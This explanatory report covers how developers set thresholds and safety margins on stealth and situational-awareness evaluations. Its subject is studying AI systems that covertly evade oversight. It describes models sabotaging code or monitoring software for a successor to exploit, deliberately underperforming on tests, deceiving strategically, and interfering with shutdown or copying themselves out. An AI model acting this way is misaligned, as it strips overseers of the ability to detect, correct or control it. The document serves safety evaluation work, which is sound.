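# Setting Thresholds and Safety Margins on Stealth and Situational-Awareness Evaluations

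## What the evaluations measure and why they need thresholds

AI developers run stealth and situational-awareness evaluations on their most capable models to test whether a model could work against its developer undetected. Stealth is the ability to pursue a goal without being noticed by oversight such as a human reviewer or an automated monitor. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of one's own deployment, such as the available tools or the limits the developer has set. Google DeepMind has published a suite of tests for each ability, and Google has reported results on them for its Gemini models. The results are counts of tasks passed. A developer that wants to act on such a count needs a threshold, a result fixed in advance that triggers a response.

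### Scheming and its prerequisites

Both suites address the risk of scheming, which Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives, meaning goals that the developer did not intend. Honest mistakes and open refusals do not count as scheming. Google's threat modelling singles out three ways a scheming model could cause severe harm, by sabotaging the code it writes, the research it helps with, or the decisions people make on its advice.

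*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), which introduced the suites, argues that all of these routes require both situational awareness and stealth. To plant a flaw in its developer's software, for example, a model must work out enough about where it is running to recognise the opportunity, and then get the flaw past whoever checks the code. Google puts the requirement at basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. If severe harm through scheming needs both, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, whatever its goals, so the developer only has to show that one is missing.

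That argument is the core of what Google DeepMind calls a scheming inability safety case, where a safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. The premise rests on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers counter with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four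 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Nobody involved in either accident was hiding a goal, so neither was a case of scheming, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a mark of severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one accepted change, made through a privileged channel, can do enormous damage while the ordinary checks are running. A covert version of the same change might require much less than top human-level stealth.

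The reviewers' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model's surroundings can supply part of what it lacks. Its instructions, stored memory and retrieved documents may give it information about its deployment, and the software that links its actions may spread a harmful result over steps that each look harmless. A test of the model alone would miss both effects. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers show that a model lacks both abilities, not just one.

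### Capability and propensity

The stealth suite measures capability, which is what a model can do when told to, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do without being told. The testers give the model a devious objective and score whether it achieves it without raising suspicion. Passing is not evidence that the model would ever choose such an objective itself. Capability is a convenient place for a developer to start, because arguing that a model can't do something avoids the harder task of proving that it has the right goals.

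Google's tests show that the propensity to manipulate can increase from one model to the next without a detectable increase in the capability. Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in a study with 610 participants, Google found no statistically significant difference in how well the two models changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

The misalignment part of the same report relied on this distinction. Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro's propensity for covert action and found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's own experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely, reasoning that the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reasoning depended on the model's low capability scores, so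 it would not apply to a later model with the same propensity and higher scores.

Propensity becomes relevant again once a model has the capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept a model that has reached the stealth and situational-awareness level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for material harm.

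The separation is less clean in the situational-awareness suite, where the model gets an ordinary task and part of what the testers want to see is whether it thinks to examine its own circumstances. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a failure could mean that the model did not understand its situation, which is a lack of capability, or that it understood and did nothing about it.

### What is in the suites

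Each suite is a set of challenges, each a single test task with an environment, a goal and a scoring rule. An attempt is one run of a model on one challenge. Google DeepMind's suites hold eleven situational-awareness challenges and five stealth challenges, four of which Google used to score Gemini 3 Pro. The testers gave the model a scaffold (software around the model that lets it act in steps), prompted it to reason and reflect along the way, and ran fifty attempts.

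In one stealth challenge, the model plays a customer-support agent that must resolve as many tickets as it can under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. Other challenges in the suite involve covering up traces, getting content past an automated classifier or influencing a person's decision. In the situational-awareness challenges, the model works as an agent on a computer system and can finish the task only if it recognises something about its own set-up. Google says the aim is to find out whether the model can reason about itself as an agent embedded in a deployment and act on that reasoning.

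Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven situational-awareness challenges depend on the same kind of realisation, and they estimated that the suite contains only about three distinct tests. The challenges also run mostly within a single session, so they don't measure awareness that a model builds up over weeks of use. In the stealth suite, the reviewers thought that two of the five challenges provided most of the evidence. Poor results on the other three could as easily come from weak planning or persuasion as from weak stealth.

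They conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures give moderate support to the claim that it could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Any threshold set on the suites has the same limitation, because it is meant to guard against what a model might do in deployment but is based on tasks in a test environment.

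### From a score to a decision

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. To tell whether Google should have worried, we also need to know which result would have led the company to add monitoring, restrict the model's access, or hold back the release. Three passes would be close to a threshold of five but far below a threshold of eleven. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability level in question, but it also said that it attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to these tests because the research was too young.

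Like Google, the Frontier Model Forum finds this difficult. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* collects their testing practices. The document describes translating test performance into a judgement about risk as one of the most challenging parts of the work, and offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to call for safeguards.

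Choosing the threshold before testing also matters, because a team that sees the result first can always find a reason to set the threshold just above it. Some developers therefore write down their scoring criteria in advance. However, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that testers often discover flaws in a design only while running it, so a rigid commitment can backfire.

A threshold has three parts. In an invented example, a suite has ten challenges, and the developer judges that a model able to pass eight of them could get around oversight. Eight passes then represents the *target level*, the capability level that no model should reach unnoticed. The testers suspect that better prompting would have produced one more pass, and they expect models to gain up to two passes before the next round of tests. They therefore set the *alert threshold*, the result that triggers an alarm, at five passes.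 The *safety margin* is the three-pass difference between the alert threshold and the target level.

If a model passes four challenges, its real ability may be five, and by the next round the developer may have a model at seven, which is still short of eight. If a model passes five, its real ability may be six, and the developer may have a model at eight before anyone tests again. The alert correctly goes off at five passes and not at four. Real cases are messier because every number here is a judgement, including the eight, which is someone's estimate of how many passes correspond to the target level of real-world ability.

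Google's terms fit this fairly well. A *Critical Capability Level* (CCL) is a level at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A *Tracked Capability Level* (TCL) is a lower level at which the harm would be significant but not severe. Google added TCLs in April 2026 and now uses them for stealth and situational awareness. For CCLs, Google describes setting alert thresholds somewhat below the critical level, so that a model does not reach that level between assessments. In its framework, Google calls this distance a "safety buffer". In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it also uses the term "safety margin" for an allowance for the limits of its threat models and tests. The invented example includes both, with one pass for weak testing and two for progress between assessments.

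### Missed crossings and false alarms

An alert threshold can fail by not triggering when a model is about to reach the target level (a missed crossing) or by triggering when no model is (a false alarm). In the example, an alert set at seven would miss the model that passed five. An alert set at three would trigger for the model that passed four, which had no prospect of reaching eight in time.

When a model crosses a threshold undetected, people keep trusting oversight that the model can get around. Barrett and colleagues describe one way this could do lasting damage. A model that helps write monitoring or testing software leaves small weaknesses in it, and a more capable successor exploits them months later. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, and rising. The next test is also unlikely to reveal the missed crossing, because a sufficiently stealthy model can defeat tests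 for stealth, and the developer may get reassuring scores from then on.

A false alarm takes up staff time, requires further testing and may delay a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for Google's cyber critical capability level (CCL), and Gemini 3 Pro set it off again by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. On a new and more realistic set, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 challenges from end to end, and Google concluded that it was still below the CCL but kept its mitigations running. After an alert on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL, but later analysis found that it had not. An early warning is supposed to come before a model reaches the CCL, so these alerts were arguably not false, but they show that an alert can create a lot of work even when nothing has gone wrong.

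False alarms also make a threshold less useful over time. If every new model sets it off, it no longer separates one model from another, and the staff who have to respond will want to raise it. Google's response to an alert may include moving the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model remains distant from the CCL.

With a given set of tests, a developer can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The balance depends on their relative cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model will reach the target level before the next test, *M* the cost of a missed crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The alert is the cheaper choice whenever

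*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed crossing is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds 5%. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes, without quantifying the difference, that developers may prefer to test too many models because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing. Assigning values to *M* and *F* is harder. Barrett and colleagues found no quantified risk targets in Google DeepMind's safety case, and without such targets the ratio of *M* to *F* remains a matter of opinion.

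A developer setting a threshold has to make several choices in order, because each depends on the ones before it. First it chooses the capability level that the alert should warn about. Then it decides what counts as passing a single challenge, since a model may succeed on only some attempts, and how many passes across the suite should trigger the alert. Next it sets a safety margin, with one allowance for ability that the tests failed to bring out and another for progress before the next round of testing. It can then try to forecast when its models will cross the threshold, and decide in advance what to do when one comes close.

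## Choosing the capability level the threshold guards

In the invented suite of ten challenges, eight passes meant that a model could get around oversight. Before choosing a number like that, a developer has to describe what a model at the target level could do, against what oversight, and how much harm could follow. Google starts from the harm when it sets its critical capability levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to do so. The set has to be minimal because if it includes more capability than the harm requires, a model can become dangerous before it reaches the level.

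### The two-prerequisite argument

Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case derives a level in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* takes the argument apart claim by claim, and in plain words it goes like this:

1. Ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.
2. Models will work under oversight at least as strong, and they resemble people closely enough for the comparison to hold.
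3. A misaligned model would therefore need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
5. Tests show that the model lacks top human-level stealth, or that it lacks basic situational awareness.
6. The model therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The argument is logically valid, so any weakness must lie in its premises. Under steps 3 and 4, severe harm requires both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, so if either is missing, severe harm does not occur.

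Because harm requires both abilities, an alert can wait until a model approaches both levels. A model that was very good at hiding its actions but knew nothing about its deployment would not trigger the alert. Barrett and colleagues think this is too lenient, since someone may simply put the missing facts in the model's instructions. A model that understood its situation but was poor at hiding could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with the support of the people around it. Google's definition of scheming excludes open harm, so that last case doesn't count against the argument on its own terms, but the other two cases are harder to dismiss.

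Testing errors are another reason to require that both abilities be absent. Suppose a model has both, and each suite has an independent 10% chance of failing to detect the ability it measures. A developer who clears the model when either ability appears absent will wrongly clear it 19% of the time, compared with 1% for a developer who requires both to appear absent. The advantage shrinks if both suites fail for the same reason, such as poor prompting, and the stricter rule also flags models that have only one of the abilities.

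### How well the premises hold up

The reviewers checked the argument with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop it. The method breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if true, and the case is complete only when no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. Each of the six reviewers first read Google DeepMind's case alone. Two of them then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also mapped possible routes to harm and built counter-cases. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

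To counter the developer's confirmation bias, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe. They also judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google had used it for one. Almost any research paper would look incomplete by these standards, so the objections to particular steps are more informative than the overall finding of gaps.

Step 2 attracts the most doubts, several of which Google DeepMind had raised itself. A company may oversee its models less strictly than its staff because strict oversight costs money. Models act faster than people and may have more opportunities to cause harm, and a model with superhuman coding ability could write something harmful that no human reviewer understands. In each case the model would need less stealth than a person. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's own tests also give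 reason for doubt, because they show that current models can sway people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers recommend lowering the requirement below top human level or providing stronger evidence about oversight.

For step 4, Google DeepMind appeals to expert consensus, but the reviewers found that it cites only two works on whether severe harm requires situational awareness. Cotra's *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022) supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but doesn't establish how much. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), argue that situational awareness enables deception, but they also discuss failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. The literature therefore gives good reason to measure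 situational awareness, but little reason to choose "basic" situational awareness as the level the threshold guards, and the safety case never defines "basic".

### Can an accident refute a claim about scheming?

Barrett and colleagues use the CrowdStrike outage and the Knight Capital trading loss as their main counter-examples to step 1. Nobody was scheming in either case, so it is fair to ask what they can prove.

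The answer depends on how broadly Google DeepMind means its claim. The safety case's headline is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the claim in the text is usually limited to severe harm via scheming. The reviewers understood the broad headline to be intentional, with Google DeepMind assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The supporting premise is equally broad. It holds that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a single employee causing severe harm by mistake would refute it.

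CrowdStrike's staff caused severe harm if the term means a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, as the reviewers assume. One estimate puts the outage's cost at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. But the reviewers had to supply this definition because the safety case has none. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve the term for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and they leave the exact line for society to draw. A computer outage might fall short of that. Google DeepMind could defend the premise by adopting the stricter meaning, but the target level would then no longer cover a multi-billion-dollar disaster.

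An accident is also evidence against the narrower claim that causing severe harm covertly and on purpose requires top human-level stealth, though it can't be a direct counterexample. People who check a software update examine the update, not the motive behind it, so a fault that gets past them when its author is unaware of it would probably also get past them if the author had planted it.

Two differences between accidents and sabotage limit how much we can infer about one from the other. First, companies release huge numbers of changes and only the rare disasters become famous, whereas a saboteur has to know in advance which fault will both escape notice and do great damage. That takes engineering skill and knowledge of the system, though not necessarily stealth. Second, an engineer who made an honest mistake can cooperate with the investigation, but a model that wants to continue its scheme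 has to survive it. This second difference matters little for a single destructive act but a great deal for a long campaign, such as gradually weakening the monitoring of future models.

The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which is a closer match. In 2008 the bank lost billions of euros on a trader's enormous unauthorised positions. He wasn't trying to harm the bank, but he deliberately concealed the positions, and the controls failed to stop him in time. Barrett and colleagues class the case as a failure of oversight rather than an example of top-human concealment. A defender of Google DeepMind's argument could reply that a trader who deceives a large bank's controls is unusually skilled, and the reviewers offer no measure of stealth to settle the matter.

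The cases show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, and that some covert routes to such harm probably don't require top human-level stealth. They don't establish how often a moderately stealthy model would succeed. A developer choosing a capability level would be safer defining the required stealth relative to the oversight actually in place, because stealth that fails against one company's code review may be enough to get past another's.

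### How Google's level changed

Google's framework has described stealth in roughly those terms since version 2.0 (February 2025), as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". If step 1 of the safety case is right, circumventing basic oversight takes top human-level stealth, and both documents describe the same level. If step 1 is wrong, a model could reach the framework's level while failing every test that requires top human-level stealth.

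The definition has kept almost the same words through three versions of the framework, while its standing has changed considerably.

| Version | Level | Harm at stake | Standing and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Severe | CCLs; automated monitoring at Level 1, further research for Level 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | The same two levels | Severe | "Illustrative" CCLs; monitoring optional; no risk acceptance criteria |
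| 3.1, April 2026 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, close to the old Level 1 | Significant but not severe | Periodic risk assessments; stated conditions for accepting the risk |

Instrumental reasoning is reasoning about how to achieve a goal, including how to deal with obstacles such as oversight. In version 2.0, a model reached Level 1 when it had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Level 2 applied when Google could not detect this or rule it out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

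Version 2.0 also linked each level to an argument that Google would have to make. Below Level 1, Google would argue that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control. Above it, Google would argue that an automated monitor was good enough to catch malicious behaviour, and would support this with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests the safeguards. A model reached Level 2 once neither argument held. Level 2 was therefore more testable than Level 1, because a monitor either passes its control evaluation or fails it.

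Google retreated from this in version 3.0. It dropped the passage about the two arguments, described the misalignment levels as exploratory and attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to them. It also now called monitoring one possible mitigation for Level 1, rather than an effective one. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the new version, put more emphasis on models that can accelerate AI research. It extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of such models, partly because of misalignment risk. It also described the instrumental reasoning levels as marking when a model "starts to think deceptively", which is misleading because the framework defines those levels by capability, not propensity.

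The April 2026 version moved the level to a lower tier but gave it a firmer role. Google changed "work out and use" relevant details of the deployment to "discover and use" them, and otherwise largely kept the old Level 1 definition. It reclassified the level as a TCL, so a capability it had associated with severe harm now counts as a source of significant harm. Google removed Level 2, and severe misalignment risk now falls under the CCLs for AI research, the higher of which covers a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities. Once a model reaches the TCL, Google promises to assess the remaining misalignment risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal uses, and to add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. It requires a full safety case only for CCLs.

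This reclassification creates a problem for the two-prerequisite argument, which concerns severe harm. If significant harm requires less stealth than severe harm, as seems likely, then proving that a model lacks top human-level stealth no longer proves that it is below the capability level. Google would need a separate argument about how much stealth significant harm requires, and version 3.1 does not contain one.

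*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post on a blog by staff of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes TCLs from alert thresholds. Although a TCL sits below the CCLs and Google introduced it to catch less extreme risks sooner, it is a capability level in its own right, so a developer that wants advance notice of it needs an alert below it. Google promises early warning evaluations of how close a model has come to a TCL, but it commits to alert thresholds only for CCLs.

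### What the wording leaves open

The GovAI post welcomes TCLs in general but calls the definition of this one "notably vague". Its author, writing in a personal capacity, finds it unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level, and considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right. The criticism is fair, although Google has published results from the two suites, which give a good indication of the evidence it would use. There is still no rule for deciding from that evidence whether a model has reached the level. A developer can know exactly how many challenges a model passed and still be unable to apply the definition, because several of its terms require judgements that a score can't provide.

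"Cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence as much as the model. A strict reader can rule out very little about any capable model, while a relaxed one might be satisfied by a single poor test result. The phrase has no fixed meaning without a probability. Suppose two developers agree that there is a 3% chance that a model could undermine their control. If one requires the chance to be below 1% and the other requires it to be below 5%, only the first will say that the model has reached the level. Better tests might lower the estimate, but the developers would still have to choose a limit.

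"Significantly undermining human control" is a matter of degree. Flynn and colleagues come closest to explaining the phrase when they describe misaligned models interfering with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations. A model that delays its own shutdown by ten seconds has interfered in that sense, and so has one that copies itself to a server outside the company. Most people would call only the second significant, but there are many cases in between, and a list of passed challenges doesn't show which of them are significant.

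The definition also depends on conditions outside the model. It refers to "basic oversight mechanisms" and assumes no "additional mitigations", so someone must decide which safeguards are basic and which are additional. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty with the safety case, which covers "internal deployment" without saying whether that means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A team's basic oversight also weakens if it starts accepting more AI-written code than its reviewers can read carefully. A model that was below the level in January could then be above it in June without any change to the model or its test scores.

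A developer could remove much of this vagueness by naming the deployment, the oversight, the forbidden result and the tolerated chance of it. For example, the level could be defined as a model that, with access to a particular code repository and under the present review process, can get a harmful change accepted in at least one attempt out of a hundred. Testers could check that directly. But such a definition covers only one route to harm, and the developer would have to rewrite it whenever the deployment changed. Google's broader wording covers routes that nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues would have the developer either justify the required abilities against an explicit description of the deployed system or make a narrower claim. A broad definition of the level with several specific ones beneath it would partly satisfy them.

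### Ruling a level out and ruling it in

Even when a developer defines the level carefully, its tests only approximate the real threat, and they can be better at ruling the level out than at showing that a model has reached it. Suppose a stealth test is easier than evading the real oversight in every way that matters, with a weaker monitor and testers who tell the model what to aim for. Any model that could evade the real oversight should pass, so a model that tries its best and fails is probably below the level. A pass is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the level, because many models that can fool a weak monitor would still fail against the real one.

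An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is at the target level, and can give the model an easy test or a hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the model is at the level | 95% | 40% |
| Chance of a pass if it is below the level | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that it is at the level, after a fail | 2% | 13% |
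| Chance that it is at the level, after a pass | 37% | 83% |

A model that fails the easy test is almost certainly below the capability level, but one that passes is still more likely to be below the level than at it. The hard test is better for showing that a model has reached the level, but failing it is only limited evidence that the model has not. Easy tests are therefore more useful to a developer making an inability argument.

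Barrett and colleagues weighed Google DeepMind's evidence in a similar way, by asking whether each result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They gave verbal grades instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the challenges overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claims and weak support for the broad ones, but the grade dropped at a different point in each suite. For stealth, they found moderate support even for the claim that the challenges reflect the skill that real scheming requires, and weak support only for the final conclusion about the model. For situational awareness, support was already weak for the claim that failing the challenges shows a lack of the basic ability.

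The support weakens because the challenges can be harder than real deployment in some respects. Google DeepMind acknowledges that they may be too hard or too specific. The testers make the stealth challenges easier by giving the model its devious objective, but the memory, documents and tools available in deployment can make real scheming easier than the challenges. A model may also fail because it plans badly or deliberately underperforms. These possibilities all lower the chance that a dangerous model would pass, so the suite is more like the hard test in the table.

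If the capability level is defined by human ability, testers also have to find out how well highly skilled people do on the same tasks. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its human baselines are few and noisy. If the people it tested were average, a model that did worse than them would certainly lack top human-level stealth, but a model that did better would not necessarily have it. Like other ways of making the test easier, a weak comparison group makes failures more informative than passes.

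When a model passes an easy suite, the developer loses its main reason for ruling out that the model can undermine human control, even though the pass doesn't show that it can. On a literal reading of Google's phrase "cannot rule out", the model reaches the TCL once the developer has no other good reason to rule this out. A developer with only the easy suite would have to treat a pass as reaching the TCL, whereas one with harder tests could investigate further, as Google did when Gemini 3 Pro set off its cyber alert.

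## Deciding when a model has passed one challenge

Most models succeed on some attempts at a challenge and fail on others. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges, after reducing fifty attempts at each one to a single pass or fail. The *pass bar* is the score at which a model counts as having passed a challenge. To set it, a developer has to choose what to compare the model with, how to treat an attempt that partly succeeds, and how to combine the attempts. Any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail without any change in the model.

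Google plots normalised scores, which put different challenges on a common scale, but neither its report on Gemini 3 Pro nor Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives a numerical pass bar in its text. For stealth, the bar appears to be human performance. The card, which covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel, reports that the model matched human performance on the customer-support challenge, and Google DeepMind counted this as passing the threshold. On a challenge about covering up traces, the model only approached human performance and didn't pass.

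For situational awareness, the threshold appears to be a fixed success rate. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind claims that the model does worse than people on stealth, but only that it fails the tasks on situational awareness. The reviewers object that Google DeepMind chose the situational-awareness pass rate arbitrarily and may have set it too low, though they don't say whether they mean the rate for one challenge or for the suite. If they mean one challenge, a low threshold would make passing easier and so cause false alarms rather than missed crossings. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish their success criteria, their reasons for each threshold and how they built any human baseline.

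### Fixed rates and human baselines

A fixed success rate, such as 25% of attempts, takes little work to apply and treats every model alike. However, the significance of that rate depends on the difficulty of the challenge. A model that gets past a careless monitor a quarter of the time may be harmless, but the same rate against a company's best monitor is alarming. The developer therefore has to argue that the chosen rate on this task corresponds to the target level.

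A human baseline makes the pass threshold meaningful when the target level is defined by human performance, as in "top human-level stealth". It suits situational awareness less well because tasks such as discovering the settings of the software that runs a model usually have no human equivalent. If testers explained enough for a person to play the part of a language model, they might give away what the challenge is supposed to test.

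A developer who uses a human baseline must decide which people to test. The median participant is too low a bar for top human-level stealth. The 95th percentile is closer, but the skill it represents depends on the population. The top 5% of people recruited online may be worse at hiding their actions than an average professional security tester. For a claim about insiders sabotaging an AI company, the natural comparison group is people with the skills of that company's engineers.

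High percentiles require many participants. The chance that a random sample of *n* people contains at least one from the top 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is only 40% for ten people. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 people, or 299 for the top 1%. A developer with a small budget could instead recruit people known to be exceptional, but would have to show that their reputation reflects skill at this kind of task.

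A small sample also makes an average unreliable. If three of ten participants succeed, the success rate in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, by the method explained below. A model that succeeds 35% of the time would be above the observed human rate of 30%, but we couldn't be confident that it was better than people. Barrett and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's advice to take its human baselines "with a pinch of salt".

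Unequal conditions can distort the comparison even with a large sample. People might get one try at a challenge while the model gets fifty, or have to learn an unfamiliar interface that the model receives as plain text. Either handicap lowers the human score relative to the model's, so the model passes too early. Giving people unlimited time or a helpful briefing would raise their score and make the model pass too late. Motivation also matters, because a paid volunteer has little reason to worry about getting caught. A fair test gives both sides the same instructions, tools and consequences, and compares the model's typical attempt with a typical person's.

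A model that nearly matches a human reference solution on average may still be worse than the best people at the task, because the reference is only one piece of human work. Google tests AI research skills with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and scores models against a carefully produced human-written solution. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96 on the normalised scale, but Google DeepMind concluded that it still lagged human performance overall.

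Google grades its cybersecurity challenges by difficulty instead of measuring how people perform on them. Easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones a graduate student, and hard ones an experienced professional. This avoids recruiting participants, but it relies on someone's judgement of how hard a task is. A similar grading for stealth would be harder to trust, because no course or profession trains people to hide their actions from an employer, so there are no comparable skill levels to grade against.

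### Partial credit

A pass should require complete success when a single mistake would make the whole attempt fail. Suppose a stealth challenge requires a model to complete a forbidden task and remove ten traces of it, and the model completes the task but misses one trace. It would score nine out of ten for removing traces, but in a real company the remaining trace might be enough to expose it.

But all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress. If a challenge has five stages and a model gets through each one 40% of the time, it completes the whole challenge on about 1% of attempts. Raising its success rate to 60% at every stage increases that to only about 8%. At a 1% rate, there is a 61% chance that fifty attempts include no successes. Google's newer cyber challenges raise this problem because they simulate full attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on them could mean anything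 from getting nowhere to failing at the last stage every time.

A developer can record partial progress without using it to decide whether the model passed. It is safer to judge whether each attempt succeeded and then count the successes than to average partial scores. An average of 50% could come from a model that always gets halfway or from one that completes the task half the time, and only the second has shown that it can do the whole task.

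In some challenges, no single action counts as success. The customer-support challenge, for example, gives the model a running score. A human score is useful in such cases because the developer can base the passing threshold on it.

### What fifty attempts can show

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would succeed on if testers could repeat the challenge indefinitely. Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate. If the threshold is 25% and a model succeeds on 12 of 50 attempts (24%), it misses the threshold by one success and could easily pass in a second round of 50.

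A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. The Wilson interval, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, works well for success rates. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate lies within *z* standard errors of *p*, where one standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of attempts. For an observed rate *r*, solving for *p* gives an interval with

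centre = (*r* + *z*²/(2*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *r* = 0.24 and *n* = 50, *z*²/*n* is 0.0768, so the centre is 0.2784 / 1.0768, or 25.9%. The half-width is 11.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The developer therefore can't conclude that the model's true rate is below the bar.

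The Wilson interval is especially useful when a model never succeeds. Its upper end is then *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), so a model that has failed all fifty of its attempts could still have a true success rate of about 7%. A simpler textbook interval, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that success is impossible.

A developer can compare either the observed rate or the upper end of the interval with the bar. With a 25% bar and 50 attempts, the first rule clears a model with at most 12 successes, and the second clears one with at most 6. The table gives each rule's chance of clearing a model at different true rates.

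| True success rate | Cleared by the observed rate | Cleared by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 15% | 97% | 36% |
| 25% | 51% | 2% |
| 35% | 7% | Under 0.1% |

When a model's true rate is exactly at the bar, judging by the observed rate clears it about half the time. Judging by the upper bound almost never clears such a model, but it also has a 64% chance of flagging a model whose true rate is 15%. A developer making an inability argument should use the upper bound, because the developer is claiming that the model can't do something, and uncertainty from too little testing should count against the developer. A developer who uses the upper bound should not allow for the same chance variation again in the safety margin.

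More attempts reduce the number of false alarms. With 200 attempts, the upper-bound rule would clear the 15% model more than 90% of the time. But models close to the bar need many more attempts. Quadrupling the number of attempts only halves the width of the interval, and showing that a model with an observed rate of 24% has a true rate below 25% would take about 7,000 attempts.

The interval reflects only chance variation, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It does not account for a faulty challenge or a poor prompt. For example, fifty failures produce an interval from 0% to 7% even if a bug made success impossible.

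### Success rate or solved at least once

Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the result depends heavily on *n*.

| True success rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 75 attempts | 200 attempts |
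|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

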